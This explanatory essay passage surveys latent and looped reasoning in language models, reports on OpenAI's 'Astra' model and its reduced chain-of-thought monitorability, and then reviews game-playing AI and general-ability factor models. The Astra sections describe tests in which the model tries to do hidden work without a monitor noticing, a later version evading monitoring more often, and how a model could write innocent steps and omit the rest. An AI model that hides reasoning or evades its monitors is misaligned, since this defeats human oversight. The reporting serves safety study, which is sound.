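Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters to test much deeper looping. It has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number after training. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + (32 × 4) + 2 = 132 layer passes, although the model stores only eight layers.

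More loops helped much more on some tasks than on others. According to Raschka, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a short passage, levelled off after about eight loops. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems and short programming tasks improved with further loops. This makes sense if people can usually see how an everyday story continues without working it out, whereas a mathematics problem has several steps that depend on each other.

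Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2 per cent of the mathematics problems, while the looped model with 32 loops solved about 9 per cent. But the looped model used far more computation per token, and at the highest settings they compare its computation to that of a model with 50 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a small model can use extra silent computation to produce better answers, but not that looping is a better use of that computation than a bigger model or a longer chain of thought.

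### Replacing written steps with vectors

Looping stops as soon as the model chooses its next token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the vector from the last layer straight back into the first layer in place of a word. The model can do this several times before it writes anything.

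To get round the lack of examples to copy, Hao and colleagues weaned the model off words gradually. They first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the second step as well, and so on until no written steps remained. The table gives the percentage of right answers on three kinds of problem:

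| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Simple logic | Logic that needs planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual training without vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

The planning problems require the model to find a route through a web of statements like "every cat is a mammal", in which many routes lead nowhere. Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues think a vector can represent several possible routes at once, while a written step commits the model to one. But the model given the same gradual training but no vectors scored 95.5, so the training accounts for nearly all of this gain.

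The vectors helped more in mathematics, where they added 12.5 points to the score from gradual training alone. Coconut still scored 8.8 points below written reasoning, though it used about a third as many tokens. Without the gradual training, when it had only right answers to learn from, Coconut did worse than a model that answered immediately. This supports the view that human text is valuable because it shows how to reach an answer.

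Coconut also loses the benefit of parallel training, because each vector depends on the one before. An example with six vectors takes seven passes, one after another. Hao and colleagues also found that Coconut helped the larger of two Llama models less. Compared with answering immediately, it improved results by about 6 points for the model with 3 billion parameters and by less than 2 for the one with 8 billion. They suggest that large models are harder to switch to reasoning without words because they have had so much training on language.

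Recurrent depth avoids the worst of both problems. The loops happen while the model processes each token, so a developer can still train on all the words of a passage at once. The model also doesn't need examples of silent thinking, because human text supplies the right next word and training can adjust a few loops until they produce it. This is much harder with many loops, since it is difficult to tell from one word at the end which of a thousand silent steps went wrong. So it isn't surprising that companies would try recurrent depth well before anything like Coconut.

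### Comparisons at equal compute

*SMELT* (2026) makes the fairest comparison of looped and ordinary models that Raschka discusses. Its researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, so a 40-layer model would make 60 layer passes for each token. They offset the extra computation by using shorter vectors, then added parameters elsewhere until the looped and ordinary models were about the same size. They tested models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary.

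From the trend in their results, they estimated that a looped model needs 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to predict text equally well. The multiplier for a developer who refuses to loop is therefore between

1 ÷ (1 − 0.068) ≈ 1.07 and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.22

That means a model without loops needs 7 to 22 per cent more compute to match one with them. A company that spends billions on training would want to avoid this, but the difference is far smaller than the 9,600 to 1 ratio in the bandwidth argument. The estimate covers only text prediction with one extra pass through half the layers. The saving could be larger for problems with many steps, where Geiping and colleagues saw the most benefit from loops.

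Other comparisons are less favourable. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) trained models that vary the number of loops per token. At the smallest size, 135 million parameters, an ordinary transformer did best. Larger looped models often beat ordinary ones, especially when the training budget was small, but several designs performed almost equally at the largest budget. If the advantage keeps shrinking as training grows, a frontier company might gain very little. *SMELT* is some evidence against this, since it found an advantage in much bigger models.

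*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tested a mixture of words and vectors. Each time the model writes a token, it combines that token with the final vector from the previous step and feeds both into the first layer. With this method, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. But this reduction in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, as companies do before releasing a model. The researchers didn't test whether adding layers would have shortened the solutions as much.

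In these experiments, silent computation worked best as a supplement to written reasoning. None produced a model that did better overall without written reasoning on hard problems.

### What happened with Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved OpenAI's new model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said the technique was recurrent depth.

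Pachocki soon replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used loops. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and becoming less reliable, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

His figure limits how much computation Astra can do between one word and the next, whether or not it loops. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. If it has 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra could make up to 240 layer passes for each token. Its silent reasoning would be equally long whether it went through 120 layers twice or had 240 separate ones. On this view, people who accepted deeper models for years have no special reason to object to a loop.

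Many critics were not reassured. Hashim reports that some of them saw any sacrifice of monitorability for performance as "crossing the Rubicon", because it would break a norm that companies had so far kept. Critics who fear that later models will loop much more also have some reason to treat loops differently from separate layers. Adding layers makes a model larger and more expensive to store, which discourages companies from adding too many, but adding loops doesn't have this drawback.

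In their 2025 position paper, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI did so in Astra's system card, the safety document that a company publishes with a new model.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whose names come first on the same position paper. In a joint letter, the three wrote that companies that rely on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising these concerns. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out.

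OpenAI has publicly vouched for the depth figure and the results in the system card. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth came from an unnamed source. The closest to confirmation is Fortune's report that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping. Understanding AI treats the loops as fact. Raschka calls them unconfirmed but highly likely, and suspects that better training methods and data improved Astra's performance much more than the loops did. None of these accounts gives the number of layers in Astra or how many times it repeats them.

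### What Astra can do in its head

Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a time horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics problems. This means it can solve about half of the problems that would take a person 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, calls this a roughly tenfold increase and says that only 5 to 9 minutes would be expected from Astra's general ability.

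The AISI had little time for testing, and it warned that the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. But another test supports the same conclusion. Understanding AI quotes an independent finding that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought are 8.6 times those of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the next best model. Astra would therefore have about a 49 per cent chance on a task where Fable 5.1 had a 10 per cent chance, and about a 90 per cent chance where Fable 5.1 had 50 per cent.

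Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI measures this as controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form of its chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Good control makes a readable chain of thought weaker evidence that a model couldn't hide anything, though it doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding something.

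Astra still seems to need writing for harder work. In one of OpenAI's tests, it had to solve an extra mathematics problem without a monitor noticing. It could solve these problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that if reasoning is complex enough to need a chain of thought, Astra probably can't do it without its monitors noticing. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is less reassuring, since a model can write down innocent parts of a plan and leave out the rest.

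A shorter chain of thought doesn't always mean more silent reasoning, since a stronger model makes fewer false starts and so has fewer to write down. Raschka notes that Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, and that Luna, a smaller model in Sol's family, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol. Few people have worried that this difference makes Sol much harder to understand than Luna.

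### Better prediction as a rival explanation

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines four possible reasons its models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models have written. It measures monitorability indirectly, by controllability and by how much a model can do without a chain of thought.

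The study found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and text written by models could increase controllability. It describes both measures as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia's news report on the study adds that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at getting past monitors.

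OpenAI judges the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4.

It makes sense that lower perplexity goes with better silent reasoning, because pretraining trains a model to answer immediately. The model has to predict what follows "17 × 23 =" in a textbook, or the conclusion of a lawyer's letter, without writing any working. To predict such texts better, it has to fit more reasoning into a single pass or learn more shortcuts like the formula 2^(n+1) + 1.

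draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated across models, and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures as OpenAI has. If this is right, part of the decline in monitorability comes from the same improvement that makes models more useful. A company could avoid that part only by accepting a worse pretrained model, or by training a good one to write down reasoning that it doesn't need to write.

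Pachocki also published the perplexity of OpenAI's models over several years. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Perplexity started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes partly from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text for the test.

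If the graph is roughly right, it could explain why Astra surprised people. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability alone can't explain the loss of monitorability, because the loss was well above the earlier trend. But for most of the period that trend covers, models were getting better mainly by learning to use written reasoning, which does less to improve what they can do without it. Once pretraining began to improve again, silent reasoning could have improved sharply even without loops.

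### How much of the gain comes from recurrence

No public comparison seems to separate the effect of recurrence on Astra from the effect of better pretraining. While he was still at OpenAI, Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. The November study, to which he contributed, found that some architectural changes do improve silent reasoning. The two claims are compatible if the architectural change in Astra was small, but outsiders can't check that until OpenAI says what the change was.

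A rough calculation suggests that loops are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Astra's horizon of 30 minutes is 3.3 to 6 times the 5 to 9 minutes expected from its general ability. Suppose Astra is twice as deep as its predecessor, and that a model's horizon grows in proportion to its depth, which nobody has shown. Loops would then account for a factor of 2, leaving a factor of 1.7 to 3 to be explained by better pretraining, familiar test problems or something else. The assumed doubling of depth could be too high or too low, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol.

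Comparing Astra with an ordinary model of the same perplexity wouldn't settle the matter either. *SMELT* found that loops themselves improve the prediction of text. If loops lowered Astra's perplexity, some of their effect would be attributed to pretraining, and recurrence would look less important than it was.

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version. In his review of its system card, Mowshowitz reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If OpenAI added loops, they may be part of the reason for this further decline, but if the number of loops stayed the same, something else must have caused it.

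The best evidence would come from training two versions of a model, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same compute, and measuring how long a problem each could solve without writing out its reasoning. Comparing their ordinary test scores, with a chain of thought allowed, would also show how much a company gives up by leaving out the loops. OpenAI's rivals need that figure to decide whether Astra's design is worth copying, and the closest public estimate is the 7 to 22 per cent implied by *SMELT*.

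## What games show about human-like and alien play

Outsiders can't train two versions of Astra and compare them, but researchers who work on games have made similar comparisons for years. They train one program on human play and another without it, then have the two play each other. A hundred games usually show which is stronger, without anyone having to judge either program's ideas.

Games also have a standard scale of strength, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player can expect to win this share of their games:

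1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent.

### Learning Go from random moves

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one at Go, a board game about surrounding territory and capturing stones. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), who announced it, explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

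*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned by playing whole games against itself. For each position, a neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network's output to try out 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network started with random settings, so its first moves were random. Training adjusts it so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates of who will win move towards the actual results. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

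After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

That result is weaker evidence about human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same games, the new one was stronger by roughly 1,200 Elo points. A player with that lead should win 99.9 per cent of games, so the new design could have produced a 100–0 score without self-play.

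AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by learning from human games and used some features of Go that its programmers had chosen. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. In a separate tournament with equal hardware and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858.

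The 327-point lead is the closest this research comes to showing that starting from human play makes a program weaker. We can't tell how much of the lead came from the human games and how much from the hand-chosen features. Both programs were also far better than any person. AlphaGo Master started from human examples but surpassed human level because it went on to learn from the results of its own games.

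### Predicting a move and choosing one

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design purely to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, and was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

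This is strong evidence against relying on imitation alone, since a program that only copies people cannot find out which of their habits are mistakes. It is weaker evidence against human-like play, because AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's about half the time, even though a Go position can have hundreds of legal moves. The larger, stronger version agreed with professionals slightly more often, on 51.3 per cent of moves.

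AlphaGo Zero also worked out for itself much of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, much as human beginners do. Later it found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually it preferred variations that nobody had known. But it learned in a different order from people, and was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn about in their first lessons.

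DeepMind soon applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi with a program called AlphaZero, and volunteers built open-source versions such as Leela. None of these programs was designed to play like a person.

### A chess program that copies people

Chess programs have been better than the best humans since at least 2005. People who want a game they can win often limit how far ahead a strong program can look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker human. They limited Stockfish, the leading traditional chess program, to 15 different search depths and measured how often each version chose the move a person had made. The strongest versions were generally the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Weak players often find good moves,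 and a program with a shallow search probably makes different mistakes from theirs.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same type of network as AlphaZero but learns from games between people on the website Lichess. They trained nine versions, each on players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to the 1900s. The site's average rating is about 1525. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than Stockfish or Leela, and each version was most accurate for players rated near its band. *Maia-2* (2024) presented a unified model.

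A version of Maia that learned from players rated 1500 would have no chance against Stockfish, partly because it is trained to copy those players, blunders included, and partly because it chooses each move without search. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055 without search, 2,130 points lower than with it. That drop is more than six times AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master. A rule requiring human-like reasoning needn't make a system copy ordinary players' mistakes or stop it from looking ahead, so Maia's weakness doesn't show that human-like chess is weak.

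To find out how much a human style hurts a program's performance, a researcher would have to let the program search and learn from results while keeping its play close to that of humans. Researchers at Meta did this in a game where a human style proved useful.

### Alien play among human allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A player can order an army to support someone else's attack, and although only one player can win outright, it is almost impossible to get far without allies. Researchers often use a version called no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

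In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA through self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which leaves no room for alliances, DORA won 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

DORA did much worse in the full seven-player game. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent of the points. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, got 11.0 per cent, but a single SearchBot playing six DORAs got only 1.1 per cent. DORA played very well with copies of itself, and any other player was at a severe disadvantage.

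DORA did poorly even among copies of itself from a different training run. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the program a second time from a different random start, then put one copy from each run among six from the other. The lone copies scored 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. There seem to be many stable ways to play Diplomacy, and self-play settles on one of them more or less by accident. When the researchers instead started training from networks trained on human games, and kept using human-like suggestions for moves, the program scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots.

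Meta's next program, Diplodocus, went further. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it aim for a combination of two things:

expected score − λ × distance from human play

The number λ (lambda) sets how much expected score the program gives up to play like a person. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent of the time, but B would raise the expected score by 0.1. After enough planning, the probability that the program chooses a move is proportional to how often people choose it, multiplied by e^(expected score/λ). If λ is 0.1, the program chooses B about 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The program therefore departs from human habits when the gain in expected score is large enough relative to λ.

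In 2022 Meta ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each:

| Program | How it learned | Average score (%) | Rank among the 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27 | 1 |
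| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty | 26 | 3 |
| BRBot | Playing against imitations of people | 23 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13 | 32 |

The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament was too small to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even clearly better than BRBot. The uncertainty about BRBot matters here because BRBot learned to score as well as it could against people, and nothing in its training rewarded resembling them. Diplodocus also chose most of its own moves with a very low λ, although it assumed its opponents would stay closer to human habits. Much of its advantage over DORA may therefore have come from modeling how people play.

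Meta followed Diplodocus with Cicero, a program that also negotiates with human players in English. A program trained only by playing copies of itself could hardly have done that, since self-play would not have taught it English.

### Why a private convention loses value

Self-play works well in chess and Go because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, the ideal strategy doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who plays strangely can only hurt themselves. When players have to cooperate, one player's strange play hurts their partner too.

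Suppose two allied armies can attack a city from the north or the south, and both routes work equally well as long as the armies take the same one. If people go north 90 per cent of the time, a program that always goes south will succeed every time with a copy of itself but only 10 per cent of the time with a person. A program that had learned to go north as people do would succeed with a person 90 per cent of the time, but it would do worse if most of the other players were programs that went south. SearchBot had this disadvantage when it played six DORAs.

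Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. Some programs learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other programs. Another practised with a model that imitated people. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained this model on about half of the games and used the rest to train a separate model of human play for testing.

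The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of program. The program that had practised with imitation humans scored higher than the self-taught ones in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In some cases it also did better with a human partner than two people did together.

The self-taught programs often failed in simple ways. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would stand waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept going in one direction, bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences were smaller with real people than with simulated ones.

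A program that imitated people usually did better than the self-taught programs in simulation but worse than the one that had learned to work with people. So the best partner had adapted to human habits without having to share them. This suggests an AI could reason in a very alien way and still work well with people, as long as it could predict them accurately.

Programs may also get some of the benefit without copying any particular group of people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that practice in a much wider range of situations might make self-taught programs better partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program that had trained with many different conventions did better in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner. But only 25 people took part, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). The variety also has to include the different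 goals people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program trained with a varied set of partners that all aimed for the highest score. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the program kept adding onions and spoiled it.

### A hole in superhuman Go

Alien play can also have weaknesses that nobody would expect in such a strong player. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program built only to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react in time and loses the whole ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search examined ten million continuations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer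 and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack still won 65 per cent of games against the KataGo of December 2023. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. The researchers then trained another attacker, which makes a larger and more oblong ring, and it won 56 per cent of games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo searched fairly deeply. The extra training had helped, since both win rates were lower than the original attack's. But KataGo had evidently not learned a general rule about rings, although people find these positions easy to handle.

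Learning from people might not have prevented this. Researchers looked for KataGo's weakness by training a program against a fixed copy of it, which nobody can do to a human professional. Meta's researchers used a similar method on DORA, which was beating top humans at two-player Diplomacy, and the program they trained to exploit it won about 90 per cent of its games. People may also have blind spots that an equally thorough search would find. Image classifiers learn from pictures and labels that people chose, yet they make mistakes that no person would make, so learning from human data does not rule out strange failures.

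The attacks show that a program can score well on average and still have a serious gap in its understanding. If a person and a program have different gaps, each can catch some of the other's errors. This is a reason to keep people involved, and they can help more if they can follow what the program is doing.

### What people can learn from alien players

A program's new ideas stop being alien if people can learn them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not know. They picked positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp.

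Four grandmasters are enough to show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them. These players were also among the best-qualified students in the world. AlphaZero didn't explain the concepts itself, so the players relied on researchers to extract them and choose clear examples.

Go offers a much larger test. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of the players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to try new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues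 found that they became associated with better decisions afterwards.

Some of this improvement may be memorisation. A professional who memorised a program's favourite openings would score higher when a similar program rated their moves, even without understanding why the moves were good. The study also can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how professionals train. But the timing makes it likely that AI caused much of the change, and it suggests that custom had kept players from considering good moves they could have found themselves. The professionals still couldn't beat the programs consistently, so there was much they hadn't learned or couldn't apply during a game.

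### From games to open-ended work

AlphaGo Zero started without human examples, but its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, a list of legal moves and a way to score every finished game. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Few jobs meet those conditions. If it took a week to find out whether a business decision had worked, 4.9 million trials run one after another would take about 94,000 years. Running many trials at once would help, but no company can make millions of real decisions as experiments.

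A simulator can replace real trials only if it is accurate. In the Overcooked study, Carroll and colleagues built a program that planned its moves using a model of its human partner. The program did well when the model matched the simulated partner exactly, but when the model was only approximately right, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse. The more freely an AI can search for unfamiliar methods, the more likely it is to find one that works only in the simulator. A person who can follow the method might notice the problem before anyone tries the method in the real world.

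The reward can also be wrong. The program that put onions in the tomato soup did what its training had rewarded, but the person wanted something else. Everyone agrees on who won a game of Go, but in most jobs people can't write down everything they want. Human examples supply some of what they leave out.

Most work also involves colleagues, customers and laws, so Diplomacy and Overcooked are probably better guides to it than Go. But conventions can change, as they did in human Go after AlphaGo, and AI systems that work mainly with each other would have less need for human conventions.

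These experiments compared programs that learned from people with programs that didn't. Both kinds chose their moves using numbers inside a network, and neither had to reason in a form people could read. AlphaGo Zero's search tries 1,600 continuations per move, or 160,000 in a game where it makes 100 moves. Reading them at one per second would take a person about 44 hours and still wouldn't explain why the network rated one position above another. So AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master doesn't measure what a language model would lose by having to write its reasoning in words.

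The Diplomacy research is more relevant to how a language model's habits change during training, because language models also start from human examples and then learn from rewards. The 2022 study tracked how well several programs predicted human moves as they trained. One program started from human games but drifted away from human play because nothing kept it close to them. Diplodocus-High, which had a penalty for drifting, became much stronger and stayed good at predicting people. Developers often use a similar penalty when they train language models. It could help keep the wording of a chain of thought familiar, though it wouldn't stop a model from leaving things out.

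## Whether one general ability explains AI test scores

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but language models take tests in law, biology, programming and many other subjects, and a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests rank the models that took them. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

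The obvious explanation for AI models' test scores is that each model has some amount of one general ability, which it uses on every test. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the same explanation holds for people's scores, and AI researchers have adopted their mathematical methods.

### The factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that they differ in a single underlying ability. In the simplest version of his model,

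score on test j = (loading of test j × general ability) + part specific to test j

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on general ability. Suppose we put scores and ability on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the specific parts have nothing to do with ability or with each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If mathematics has a loading of 0.9, programming 0.8 and history 0.7, the correlations are:

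- mathematics and programming: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- mathematics and history: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- programming and history: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that comes from general ability. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 per cent, or about 65 per cent on average.

Researchers can't observe the ability, so they work backwards from the correlations. The squared loading for mathematics, for example, is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81. With only three positively correlated tests, this calculation almost always gives an answer, so it can't show that the model is wrong. A fourth test makes that possible. If its loading is 0.6, its correlations with the other three are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and there are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations gives the same number each way:

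0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 ≈ 0.30

If real scores differ greatly from this pattern, one factor isn't enough to explain them. Factor analysis makes this kind of comparison for many tests at once. Many AI researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Principal component analysis doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from factor analysis.

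### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, objected that tests can correlate just because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose there are 10,000 small, unrelated abilities, such as knowing a particular theorem or noticing a double negative. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in those abilities. The mathematics test draws on 8,100 of them, the programming test on 6,400 and the history test on 4,900.

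Mathematics and programming will have about 81 per cent of programming's 6,400 abilities in common, which is 5,184. If all the abilities vary equally, the correlation between the two tests is

5,184 ÷ √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 ÷ 7,200 = 0.72

The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.63 between mathematics and history and 0.56 between programming and history. The single ability produced exactly the same correlations, so nobody could tell from them which explanation was right.

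The explanations differ on what would happen if someone tried to improve the scores. If there is one general ability, raising it raises all three scores. Thomson's model has no such ability, and a teacher who improved 100 of the small abilities would raise each score only slightly. Abilities might also help each other grow, as learning to read helps a child learn history. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical regularity from general intelligence as a cause. Nearly everyone accepts the statistical regularity, including Pinker, who otherwise rejects the concept of general intelligence.

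Thomson's model may suit language models better than it suits people. If language models work from ready-made templates, as *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take* argues, a language model with more templates would do better on nearly every test.

### Studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, explained 82 per cent of the variation, and none explained more than 33 per cent. They acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor because they had so few models. The factors correlated with each other, so the results don't rule out a general factor behind them.

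*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a stronger general factor in a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, removed those that seemed too similar to others, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in studies of people. But the tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, with no spatial problems, and some were close to duplicates. For instance, the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99.

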